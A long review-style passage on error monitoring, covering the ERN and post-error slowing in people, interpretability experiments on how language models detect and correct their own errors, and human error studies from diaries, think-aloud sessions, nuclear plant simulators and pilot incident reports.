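Recordings from inside the brain can show where the ERN arises, but scalp recordings alone can't, because many arrangements of sources would produce the same voltages on the head. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and some of these patients agree to take part in experiments while the electrodes are in place.

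Fu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Single-neuron correlates of error monitoring and post-error adjustments*, recorded 1,171 neurons in 29 patients. About half were in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, the upper part of the region linked to the ERN, and the rest were in the pre-supplementary motor area, which lies above it and helps to prepare movements. The patients did a Stroop task, in which they saw the name of a colour and had to press the button for the colour of the letters, so the correct response to "green" in red letters was the red button. They took about 225 milliseconds longer to respond when the word and colour differed. They made errors on 7.2% of trials.

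The analysis covered the one second after each button press, before the patient received any feedback. Of the 830 neurons from sessions with enough errors to analyse, 332 fired at different rates after errors than after correct responses. About two-thirds of these fired more after an error, and the rest fired less. Each was a weak detector on its own. Comparing a typical error neuron's firing rates on one error trial and one correct trial would identify the error about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A brain that pooled signals from many such neurons could presumably detect errors much more reliably.

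The error signal appeared first in the pre-supplementary motor area and about 50 milliseconds later in the cingulate. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN*, which summarises recordings from inside the brains of people and monkeys, reports the same order. This order alone doesn't prove that one region sends the signal to the other, since both might receive it from elsewhere with different delays. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates* (Fu, Sajad and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence. In sessions that recorded both regions, the cingulate signal occurred only after a signal in the supplementary motor area.

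This order matters for the older idea that the cingulate detects errors. In the review's interpretation, motor regions detect the error and pass it to the cingulate, which uses it to update the brain's predictions about its own actions. The review also notes that the neurons' firing is tied in time to the muscle contraction, not to anything the person sees.

### Errors that stop halfway

People also correct many errors before they have finished making them. Electrodes on the arms can pick up a faint contraction in the muscle for the wrong response, followed by the correct response at full strength. The person never presses the wrong key. Blavier and colleagues call this partial error an "error sketch". It is more common when distracting letters are linked to the wrong response, and the correct response then takes longer.

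Blavier and colleagues cite studies in which people made ten times as many error sketches (false starts corrected before the wrong response was complete) as full errors. That ratio can't hold everywhere, because with Rabbitt's error rate of about one trial in twenty, it would mean a false start on half of all trials. It must also depend on how faint a contraction the researchers count. Even so, completed errors clearly underestimate how often people begin to go wrong. Blavier and colleagues add that all the sketches were corrected in time, but this is true by definition, because a false start that ended in the wrong response would count as an error.

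Vidal and colleagues reported in 2000 that these false starts produce an ERN but no Pe. If the Pe marks awareness, people don't usually notice that they nearly pressed the wrong key. That inference is based on the missing Pe, not on what the participants reported.

### Typists who believed the screen

In key-press experiments, what people do usually matches what they see. In 2010, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump separated the two by having skilled typists type single words while a computer displayed the result. The display was usually accurate, but the computer occasionally and secretly corrected a typist's error or inserted an error into a correctly typed word.

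When Logan and Crump asked the typists which words they had got wrong, the typists answered according to what appeared on the screen. They took credit for words that the computer had corrected and accepted blame for errors that it had inserted. But their typing slowed down after their own errors, including those that never appeared on the screen, and did not slow down after inserted ones.

Afterwards the experimenters asked the typists whether they had noticed anything about their errors, and then, more directly, whether the computer might have displayed a word correctly after they had mistyped it. According to National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing*, about 20% said they had noticed nothing unusual, even after the direct question. Some of the other 80% may have recognized the trick only when asked, because the question itself reveals it.

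Logan and Crump concluded that typists have two ways of detecting errors. An outer loop handles words and checks what appears on the screen, while an inner loop turns words into keystrokes and checks the fingers. Alternatively, some typists may have felt the wrong key but changed their minds when they saw the correct word, which would be sensible because a screen normally shows what one typed. On either account, the information that slowed the typists' fingers did not reach their reports. A researcher who relied on reports alone would have concluded that these errors went undetected.

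### Why people slow down after an error

The typists' hesitation is an example of post-error slowing. In the eye-movement experiment, students were 26 milliseconds slower than average after a noticed error. In the Stroop experiment, patients responded about 64 milliseconds more slowly on correct trials after an error than on correct trials after another correct trial. The size of the effect depends partly on how researchers calculate it. When Fu and colleagues looked only at four-trial runs of two correct trials, an error and another correct trial, the median slowing was 33 milliseconds. Comparing nearby trials helps researchers avoid mistaking general slowness during a tired or distracted stretch, when errors are also more common, for a reaction to the errors.

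Rabbitt thought that people slow down on purpose after an error because they know they have been going too fast and want to be more accurate. On this reading, slowing is a sign of good self-monitoring, and the next response should be more accurate.

The rival explanation is that people slow down after an error because it is rare and surprising, which draws their attention away from the task for a moment. In 2009 Wim Notebaert and colleagues tested this by making a task so difficult that correct responses became rarer than errors. People then slowed down after correct responses. In a second experiment, they slowed down after an unexpected sound that had nothing to do with the task. Caution can't easily explain either result, because neither slowdown followed an error.

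The surprise account has trouble explaining the typing experiment, in which inserted errors were rare and presumably unexpected but did not slow the typists. Supporters could answer that skilled typists pay little attention to the screen while typing. The students' eye movements don't help to decide between caution and surprise, because an error that nobody notices should cause neither.

The results of these two experiments also seem to conflict on whether slowing requires awareness. Students did not slow down after errors they missed, but typists slowed down after errors they later denied. Timing may explain the difference. The typists hesitated while typing, before they gave their verdict, whereas the students' next trial began after they had had the chance to report the error. Although neither experiment tested this directly, some immediate slowing might need no awareness, while slowing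 that lasts until the next decision does.

Response times alone are a poor way to tell whether someone is reacting to an error with caution or surprise. Schroder and Moser (2014), in *Improving the study of error monitoring with consideration of behavioral performance measures*, recommend that researchers report several kinds of adjustment after errors. Accuracy is the obvious measure to add, since someone who has become careful should do better on the next trial, while someone still distracted by the error may do worse. A longer gap between trials would also help, because distraction should fade during the gap while caution could last.

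The brain recordings partly explain how slowing comes about. Gehring's group found that larger ERNs went with slower, more careful responses on the next trial, but several later EEG studies found no such relationship. In Fu and colleagues' patients, the amount of slowing was related to how closely error neurons in the cingulate fired in step with the local ERN. It was also related to a separate group of cingulate neurons whose firing depended on whether the previous trial had been an error. Fu and colleagues suggest that the scalp ERN mostly reflects the signal that an error has occurred, while later processing in the cingulate determines what the person does about it. In rodents, drugs that inactivate the medial frontal cortex abolish the slowing, which is better evidence than any correlation that this region helps cause it. These findings don't settle whether the slowing is caution or distraction,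 because both would start with an error signal.

### Wrong beliefs and longer tasks

People have a fast error signal that needs no feedback. The neurons recorded during the Stroop task distinguished errors from correct responses before the patients learned the result, and the students' eyes turned back before the cross appeared. But nearly all the errors in these experiments are slips. The experimenter explains the rule at the start and the participant understands it, so the only difficulty is following it quickly.

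The ERN is of little use when people are wrong about which response is right. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Dehaene, Posner and Tucker, who found an ERN when people had the right response in mind but carried it out wrongly. They found none when people had failed to recall the right response and carried out the wrong one as intended. The faint-letter experiment produced the opposite failure, a large ERN after correct responses that people were sure were wrong. In both cases the ERN depended on which response people believed was right.

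Experimenters also need many errors, so they design the task to produce them. Dumsky and colleagues told participants to respond faster whenever their error rate on trials with a visible letter fell below about one in six. People who expect to err that often may watch for errors more closely than people who get one step in several hundred wrong at work.

Longer tasks are hard to study with EEG. Researchers can average hundreds of trials only because each error happens at a definite moment, when a finger or an eye moves the wrong way. A bookkeeper who misunderstands a tax rule in the morning and consistently applies that misunderstanding all day never makes a movement that conflicts with the plan, so there is no obvious point at which to line up the recordings.

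## Controlled experiments on language models

Researchers can record single neurons in a person only when a surgeon has a medical reason to implant electrodes. In an open language model, which anyone can download and run, they can read every activation, which is a number the network computes for a token at a given layer. They can also overwrite these numbers, rerun the same question and see what changes.

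A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to predict something, such as whether an answer is wrong. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of another, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. By this measure, the typical error neuron in the Stroop experiment scored about 0.6. Finally, d′ ("d-prime") measures how well a judge tells correct answers from wrong ones, separately from any general leaning towards accepting them:

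$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, $F$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell correct answers from wrong ones.

### Asking a model to check its answer

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested the second-order theory, which co-author Nathaniel Daw helped devise. In this theory, the part of a system that judges a choice has its own signal. Their main subject was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which answered 7,227 trivia questions. They told it not to reason in writing and had it always choose the most probable token, so its errors were its best guesses rather than accidents of sampling.

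Gemma first gave a short answer and picked one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A new prompt then showed it the question and its own answer, and it had to write Y or N to indicate whether the answer was correct. After receiving this verdict, it gave a final answer.

The probe read the activations at the newline just after the answer in the checking prompt. A transformer's activations at each position depend only on the text up to that position, so these could reflect the question and the answer but not the instruction to verify, which came later. If they already distinguish good answers from bad ones, the model computed that distinction before it processed the instruction.

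Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It confirmed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.67. These rates imply that it rejected about 560 wrong answers and 110 correct ones, so about five in six of its rejections were correct. People in Rabbitt's experiments caught far more of their errors, but they knew the rule and had pressed the wrong key. Gemma's errors look more like mistakes than slips, because it wrote the answer to which it assigned the highest probability.

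The probability Gemma gave to an answer's tokens did not predict which of its wrong answers it would catch (AUROC .481). Its stated confidence was a better predictor (.737), and the probe was the best (.958). Other analyses in the paper give .530 for token probability, .703 for confidence and .892 for the probe, which is the same ranking. A first-order system can judge its choice only from the signal behind that choice, so this result favours the second-order theory. However, token probability is a rough measure of that signal, because it also falls when a model knows a name but is unsure how to write it.

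Kumaran and colleagues trained this probe to predict Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer was true, so the .958 does not show that Gemma internally detected nearly all its errors. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and only 0.46 with the correctness of the answer. For most of the errors that Gemma endorsed, the signal at the newline also favoured the wrong answer.

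Noticing an error also didn't mean that Gemma could fix it. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had endorsed, but only about a third of these changes produced the right answer. Neither its confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would succeed. A probe trained to predict this did so only modestly, with an AUROC of .614 over 856 changed answers. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, which means about 15% fewer errors.

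Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, gave similar results, with a d′ of 1.63. On the model's wrong answers, the probe predicted the verdict with an AUROC of .917, compared with .646 for the model's confidence and token probabilities combined.

Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma judge another model's wrong answers, labelled "the candidate's answer". Gemma endorsed 31% of the most plausible of these, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers on the same set of questions. This gap could arise without favouritism, because Gemma could correctly answer most of the questions behind the other model's answers but had got those behind its own errors wrong.

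In all these tests, researchers asked Gemma whether the answer was correct. The results show that it could catch about a third of its errors when asked, but not that it would have reconsidered its answers unprompted. An agent midway through a forty-step task gets no such question unless the harness or a user supplies one, or the agent has learned to ask itself.

### Whether the signal does anything

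A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether the newline signal affects Gemma's verdict, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. Gemma could then hardly tell correct answers from wrong ones, and d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09 on 1,000 questions. Next they used activation patching to restore the original activations at the newline alone, in one middle layer. This raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. A probe could also predict the verdict from the token after the newline, but restoring that token's activations had no effect.

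Knocking out the newline signal alone did not impair error detection either, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. In one middle layer, knocking out the answer token reduced d′ to 0.82, and knocking out both reduced it to 0.31. The newline signal can therefore restore most of Gemma's ability to detect errors, but Gemma can also detect them without it.

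A signal that can drive a verdict may not be able to improve the answer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models that solved maths problems in writing. On 200 new problems, a probe separated Qwen 2.5 3B's wrong solutions from its correct ones with an AUROC of .953. When asked for its confidence, the model gave its wrong solutions an average of 4.55 out of 5, only slightly less than the 4.87 it gave its correct ones.

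Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to raise accuracy, and nothing helped much:

- Removing the probe's "error direction" from the activations during reasoning gained at most 4 percentage points, and a strong dose cost the smaller of two models 6.
- Choosing the solution with the lowest error score from several attempts worked about as well as choosing at random, and usually worse than a majority vote.
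- Having the models always try again lowered accuracy by 3 points. Even when they tried again only after real errors, they gained just 1 point.
- Mixing in activations from a correct solution made accuracy collapse, in one case to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", like a thermometer that registers a fever without curing it. The comparison seems fair for these interventions, but the collapse may only show that transplanting activations from one solution into another is too crude. Training a model to act on the signal might work better, but they did not test that.

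The probe may also sometimes be detecting that a problem is hard rather than that the solution contains an error. It could predict failure from the first step of a solution with an AUROC of about .79, before any error had appeared in the text. To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong ones generally scored higher, but each model had only 13 to 24 usable problems, and the one reasoning model they tested showed no reliable difference.

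Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, studied errors that look more like slips. Their prompts assigned one word to a label such as "apple" and another word to a label such as "banana", with filler text in between. The model then had to give the word for the first label, and small models often gave the wrong one. When Qwen 2.5 3B did so, a probe on its last layer could still recover the correct word 74% of the time, against 2% by chance. The network held traces of the right answer while it produced the wrong one, so a comparator would have had the information needed to detect the error.

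Reminders nearly eliminated these errors. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen got none of 400 questions right, but it got 399 right when the experimenters repeated the correct pairing every 128 tokens. The experimenters knew in advance which pairing they would test. A harness could similarly repeat facts that are sure to matter, like the dates of a trip.

### Testing confidence through decisions

When a model reports how confident it is, it may only be imitating how people write about confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) therefore uses a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial.

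In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate did on earlier questions, then decides whether to answer each new question or delegate it to the teammate. A model that can use its own confidence should delegate the questions it would get wrong. A model could also succeed by delegating questions that look difficult to everyone, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty.

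Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation between a model's decision to answer and its earlier success on the question never exceeded 0.3. For models whose token probabilities were available, he also measured how widely the probability was spread over the possible answers. This spread predicted the decision better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 in the best model. Newer models generally did better, and the game may underestimate some of them because they rarely delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record.

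In the Second Chance Game, the model is told that its previous answer to a question was wrong and has to give a different one. It can't see its previous answer, so it has to work out what it would have said. Repeating a question can itself change a model's answer, so in a control condition Ackerman told the model that its response had been "lost in transmission". In his conference slides, Ackerman reports that only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 gave results on both question sets that simpler strategies, such as choosing at random, could not explain.

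The newest model in these games dates from August 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. An agent also seldom has to guess its previous answer, because that answer is normally in its trajectory. The Delegate Game is more like an agent's work, since an agent often has to decide whether to go ahead or ask someone.

### Errors planted in a model's own words

Early tests of self-correction were discouraging. In 2024, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that models asked to recheck their reasoning without outside help often changed correct answers to wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues found that models could fix an error when given its location, but had trouble finding errors on their own.

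Those models had no special training in long reasoning. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the test by Tyen and colleagues, in which a model has to find the first wrong step in a written solution. These are some of the percentages that models got right:

| Model | Matching brackets | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Tracking objects | Sorting words |
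|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
| o3 (a reasoning model) | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

The two Qwen models are the same size, so the difference between them comes mostly from training and from the reasoning they write. The difference is large for sorting words and almost zero for arithmetic.

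Finding an error in somebody else's solution is still not the same as catching one's own. The experiment by Tsui, which put the same error in a user's message or in the model's own reply, separates the two. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's own reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

A small Llama model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 answered very simple questions correctly 90.6% of the time when the error was in the user's message, but only 46.2% of the time when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 49%. On harder maths problems, the same model had almost no blind spot. Training on reasoning therefore shrinks the blind spot a great deal on average, but doesn't remove it everywhere.

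The simplest remedy was to add "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, which reduced the average blind spot of Tsui's 14 ordinary models by 89.3%. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B recovered from only 4.5% of the planted errors. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, not far below the 89.4% it achieved with reasoning switched on. The model could evidently already correct these errors, but it needed a cue to start. Tsui also trained a Llama model on 5,306 examples of text containing corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%.

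Tsui put "Wait" directly after a known error in every test item, so the results don't show how often adding the word to an agent would lead it to abandon a correct answer. Yuan and colleagues found that always trying again lowered accuracy slightly, which suggests that doubting every answer can introduce more errors than it corrects.

Reasoning models write "wait" without being prompted to. Von Recum and colleagues tested nine of these models on 600 competition maths problems that all nine had already solved. They cut each model's written reasoning at one of five points, tampered with it, and let the model continue. The tampering included adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly every problem in a majority of attempts. Larger models did better, and early tampering did more damage than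 late tampering.

Expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check" seemed to help the models recover. Paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its content removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy. Because every model had already solved every problem, the experiment covers only errors that the model had the knowledge to correct.

Reasoning models can also get past an error without correcting it in writing. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often gave the right final answer even though a planted error had corrupted their earlier reasoning. Some agents in ReInBench similarly recovered without any sign of recognising the problem. Someone monitoring an agent by reading its reasoning could miss the recovery or conclude that the answer must be wrong.

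Models find it harder to correct their own errors than planted ones. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared how often reasoning models and ordinary models recovered from failures in their own reasoning. Reasoning models recovered from 40.8% of failures on maths problems and 23.0% on visual puzzles, compared with 17.8% and 8.4% for ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, however, ordinary models recovered more often. Even in maths, reasoning models left more than half of their failures uncorrected, far from the near-perfect scores with planted errors. A planted step conflicts with reasoning that was going well, whereas a model's own wrong step probably follows from a misunderstanding that is still in place.

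### Errors that lead to more errors

When an agent leaves an error uncorrected, the error stays in its context as it works. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a task that needs no planning and almost no knowledge. The model receives a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the experimenter names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But with reasoning switched off, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

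If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of $s$ is about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. If it also caught and fully repaired half its errors, its effective accuracy would be 99.5%, and the number of steps would double to about 138. Repairing nine errors in ten would raise the number to about 690. Self-monitoring can therefore help a lot on a long task even if it misses many errors.

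The formula assumes that $p$ stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer. To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of length, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the total correctly from its previous value, so earlier errors did not count against it. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did. Making models larger removed most of the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They explain it as a result of how language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, since a record full of errors is most likely to continue with another.

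People tend to slow down after an error, either because they become more cautious or because the error distracts them. Any harm from the distraction should fade within moments, but a model's errors stay in its context and continue to affect it.

Reasoning removed the effect in the models that Sinha and colleagues tested. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be why the errors had no effect, even though they were still in the context. Another possible cause is that reinforcement learning trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. Removing the history also helped models without reasoning, while telling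 them to verify their answers did not completely solve the problem. Ignoring the past works when a model can recalculate everything from the original instructions, but an agent that has already deleted a file or sent an email can't start afresh in this way.

The closest parallel to post-error slowing in these experiments is the extra text that reasoning models write after someone tampers with their reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues found that the reasoning could more than triple in length. Planted errors had this effect, but so did random characters and irrelevant text. People likewise slowed down after an unexpected sound in the experiment by Notebaert and colleagues. So neither slowing in people nor extra text from a model is good evidence that an error has been detected, because something merely unexpected can cause the same response.

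### Comparison with the error-related negativity

Like the ERN, the signal in Gemma is present before any feedback on whether the answer was right. It appears in the activations at the newline, which came before the instruction to check the answer. The patching experiment also gives stronger evidence that the signal affects the verdict than EEG can give for the ERN, because researchers can't restore a brain signal after removing it.

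In other respects, Gemma's signal looks more like the Pe, a brain signal that follows the ERN. The Pe was much weaker when students didn't notice that their eye movements were wrong, and Gemma's signal likewise differed sharply between the errors Gemma flagged and those it endorsed. The signal also appeared after errors in which Gemma had the wrong answer in mind, whereas the ERN is usually absent when people make such errors.

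Timing is harder to compare. The ERN can begin with the first muscle activity of the wrong response, but a transformer's steps don't correspond to milliseconds. Kumaran and colleagues read the signal after the answer was complete, while Gemma was processing it again in a new prompt, so their experiment can't show whether a similar signal arises while a model is still writing a wrong answer. An agent's harness could use the signal to stop a bad tool call only if the signal came before the call was sent.

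People also correct their errors without being asked. The students turned their eyes back after nearly all their wrong movements, including those they never reported. The ordinary models in Tsui's experiment often left a planted error alone until the word "Wait" followed it. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use an internal signal like Gemma's to decide when to backtrack, but they did not test this. An experiment could find the signal at intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, suppress it, and see whether the model stops writing "wait" after its errors.

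## Diaries, think-aloud studies and incident reports of human error

In the experiments on key presses and trivia questions, the researcher knew the right answer and when to look for a reaction. In ordinary work, a wrong figure in a calculation can go unnoticed for ten minutes, and a forgotten appointment for a week. Psychologists have studied such errors by asking people to think aloud while solving a problem or to keep a diary, by watching crews in simulators, and by reading pilots' incident reports.

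### Thinking aloud over a problem

In 1984 Allwood reported a study in which 16 people solved two statistics problems while saying what they were thinking. In earlier work with Montgomery, published in 1982, he had found four kinds of episode in which people check their work, which Blavier and colleagues describe:

- In an affirmative evaluation, the person compares a result with what they know about the result they should get.
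- In a standard check, they look over the work without suspecting anything in particular.
- In an error suspicion, a result or procedure puzzles them, but they can't say what might be wrong.
- In a direct error hypothesis, they suddenly detect an error, or think they do, and already have an idea of what it is.

Allwood's participants caught 69% of their errors. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, gives the figures for execution errors, which correspond to slips, and for errors in the solution method, which correspond to mistakes:

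| How people caught the error | Execution errors | Errors of method |
|---|---|---|
| Direct error hypothesis | 64% | 23% |
| Error suspicion | 22% | 26% |
| Standard check | 2% | 5% |
| Total caught | 87% | 52% |

(The parts add up to slightly more than the totals.) People usually caught an execution error suddenly, though sometimes well after making it. They missed about half of their errors of method and often caught the rest because a result puzzled them. Standard checks caught almost nothing, but this may be because people rarely made them, since these figures don't show how often they did.

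About 9% of the errors were skipped steps. If this is a share of all the errors people made, the figures imply that they caught only about a quarter of the errors that were neither execution errors nor errors of method, a group made up mostly of skipped steps. Either way, Allwood's results suggest that people find it hard to notice their own omissions.

When asked to check its answers to trivia questions, Gemma rejected about a third of the wrong ones. Allwood's participants, who were solving statistics problems, caught about half of their errors of method without being asked to check. The comparison is rough, partly because only the statistics problems produce intermediate results that can look wrong.

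In 1987, Rizzo and colleagues used Allwood's categories to study 16 people as they searched for and combined items in a computer database. They divided mistakes by how the person arrived at the plan. In a rule-based mistake, the person applies a bad rule, or applies a familiar rule to a situation it doesn't fit. In a knowledge-based mistake, the person has no rule for the situation and works out a wrong solution from incomplete knowledge. The participants caught 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, or 86%. In each cell below, the first percentage comes from a condition in which task difficulty varied between sessions, and the second from a condition in which people looked for a different item each time, but always in the same record.

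| | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct error hypothesis | 72%, 82% | 42%, 82% | 15%, 29% |
| Error suspicion | 4%, 4% | 35%, 10% | 57%, 37% |
| Standard check | 7%, 5% | 9%, 3% | 10%, 2% |
| Not detected | 16%, 5% | 14%, 6% | 18%, 32% |

In both conditions, people seldom caught knowledge-based mistakes suddenly and more often became suspicious first. In the first condition, they missed roughly the same share of every type of error. In the second, they missed about a third of knowledge-based mistakes, a larger share than for other errors. So the type of error seems to affect how people notice it more consistently than whether they notice it.

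### Everyday errors and forgotten intentions

Think-aloud sessions on statistics problems and database searches last about an hour, and the participants know that a researcher is listening. Sellen's diary study, the source of the nearly 600 errors in *Detection of Everyday Errors*, covered whatever people were doing. Alexander takes her figures from Sellen's 1990 account, in which 75 people wrote down their errors during the day and how they had detected them. They detected 39.5% of their errors from the outcome, 11.2% from the action itself and 7.6% because something blocked the next step. Another person had to intervene in 15.6% of cases.

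The remaining 26.2% were lapses, which Sellen left out of that account because she thought people detect them by a fundamentally different process. A person who carries out an action wrongly can usually compare the result with what they expected. Someone who forgets to post a letter has no new result to compare, because the letter stays in the bag. Sellen's participants typically became aware of a lapse when an object or a thought reminded them, when a goal remained unsatisfied, or when they went back over what they had done.

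Blavier and colleagues argue that detecting errors depends on prospective memory, which means remembering to carry out an intention later. People rarely act the moment they form a plan, so they have to store the intention and retrieve it at the right time. In a lapse, they retrieve it too late or not at all. To notice the lapse, they need the same intention they failed to retrieve. Blavier and colleagues also give a role to output monitoring, which means keeping track of whether one has already carried out an intention. For example, a nurse who wrongly remembers giving a tablet has no reason to go back and give it.

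An agent that lists its intentions, like the one that edited its only copy of a spreadsheet, still has to check the list at the right moment.

Remembering the intention doesn't help someone detect a mistake, because the action matches the intention. Someone who thinks their 8:50 train departs at 9:15 will leave home when they meant to and discover the mistake only at the empty platform. Many outcomes are harder to judge than an empty platform. Blavier and colleagues note that people's expectations are only as precise as their goals, which can be very vague. Someone who sets out to "tidy up" a report may have no clear idea what a bad outcome would look like.

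### Why crews hold on to a wrong diagnosis

In 1984 David Woods published a study of how nuclear power plant crews handled simulated emergencies. According to Blavier and colleagues' summary, operators easily detected their own errors of execution, but their wrong diagnoses were detected only when an outsider with a fresh mind intervened.

The usual explanation is fixation, which means keeping one's first interpretation of a situation despite contrary evidence. Woods later helped build a computer simulation of how operators reason in an emergency. The report on it, *Cognitive Environment Simulation* by Woods, Roth and Pople, traces fixation to two failures. Operators may not notice that new evidence conflicts with their explanation, or they may notice the conflict and still not revise it.

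Suppose the level and pressure of a reactor's cooling water are falling while pumps add water at a very high rate. A leak from the cooling system would explain all of this. Then the level and pressure stop falling, while the pumps are still adding water at an extremely high rate and the operators have closed the line that normally draws water off. The operators should now consider whether the break is instead in the pipe that supplies the extra water. If that pipe has broken beyond the flow sensor, the sensor registers a high flow, but much of the water never reaches the reactor. A crew that has already settled on the first leak may take the high flow as further confirmation of it.

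Woods and colleagues explain how this can happen by distinguishing abnormal readings from unexpected ones. A low water level in a steam generator is abnormal because it is below its target. But operators know that the level always drops for a while after the reactor shuts down, so they are right to ignore the reading and its alarm then. They would also expect a low level if they thought the pipe feeding the generator had broken. If they are wrong about the pipe, the low level still looks like a consequence of the break, so they have no reason to look for its real cause. They may even stop checking an instrument because they feel sure of what it will show.

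Fixation can take different forms. De Keyser and Woods (1990) described people who repeated one action or rechecked the same instruments although nothing improved. Others went through many hypotheses but never considered the right one, and some explained away every sign that anything was wrong. Van Eekhout and Rouse (1981) observed something similar among marine engineers in a simulated engine control room. The engineers made 86 errors, 26% of them in identifying the fault. They tended to accept a partial match between what they expected and what they saw, without looking for evidence against it.

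Operators should not reconsider their diagnosis at every odd reading, because alarms are often false and a crew that changes its mind each time may never form a coherent picture. Woods and colleagues suggest that a problem solver who starts with a separate explanation for each finding, and merges them later, should resist fixation better than one who assumes a single cause. This approach takes more work, even when the situation is simple.

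A newcomer has not yet accepted an explanation, so contrary evidence still looks strange. According to Blavier and colleagues, Doireau and colleagues (1997) found that outsiders detected about 30% of errors, while people recovered from about 90% of the errors they detected themselves. The second figure measures recovery after detection, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Outsiders did better if they were experts and if they saw the error happen.

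Newcomers also detected mistakes more easily than slips, whereas people find slips easier to detect in their own work. A newcomer can't see what the person intended, so a slip may look deliberate, but a mistake conflicts with what a newcomer with expertise knows. For an agent, the closest equivalent would be a model given the evidence without the first model's explanation of it.

### Incident reports from airline pilots

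Alexander looked for the same patterns in real flights for her thesis, and she and Nadine Sarter published an article from it in 2000. She used reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US aviation authority and NASA set up in 1975. Anyone can report an unsafe situation to it, and pilots who report their own unintentional violations can avoid fines and penalties, within limits. She could use 245 of the 1,091 reports that fitted her criteria. Many of the others did not explain how anyone had noticed the error. Two researchers classified each report independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

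In one slip, a captain understood that he should descend to 8,000 feet but set 3,000. In one lapse, a captain meant to level off at 10,000 feet, but his first officer distracted him and he kept climbing. In one mistake, a captain waited for the aircraft's automatic voice calls at 30 and 20 feet before raising the nose for landing. He did not know that the system skips these calls when the aircraft descends too fast, and he landed very hard.

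The reports gave enough detail to show who had detected the error in 218 cases:

| Who detected the error | Slips (43) | Lapses (85) | Mistakes (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot who made it | 14% | 26% | 19% |
| Another crew member | 26% | 16% | 22% |
| Air traffic control | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| Other ground staff | 0% | 6% | 3% |

Pilots caught a smaller share of their slips than of their lapses and mistakes, though the differences were not statistically significant. This table therefore doesn't support the conclusion in Alexander's abstract that pilots seem to correct slips themselves but find lapses and mistakes harder to detect. Her better evidence is that only 49 of the reported errors were slips, compared with 101 lapses and 94 mistakes. People make slips often, so pilots probably correct most of them before there is anything to report.

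Many of the mistakes began with a misunderstanding between pilots and controllers. A pilot who mishears an instruction and follows what they heard sees no conflict between the instruction and their actions, but the controller can compare what the aircraft is doing with the instruction actually given.

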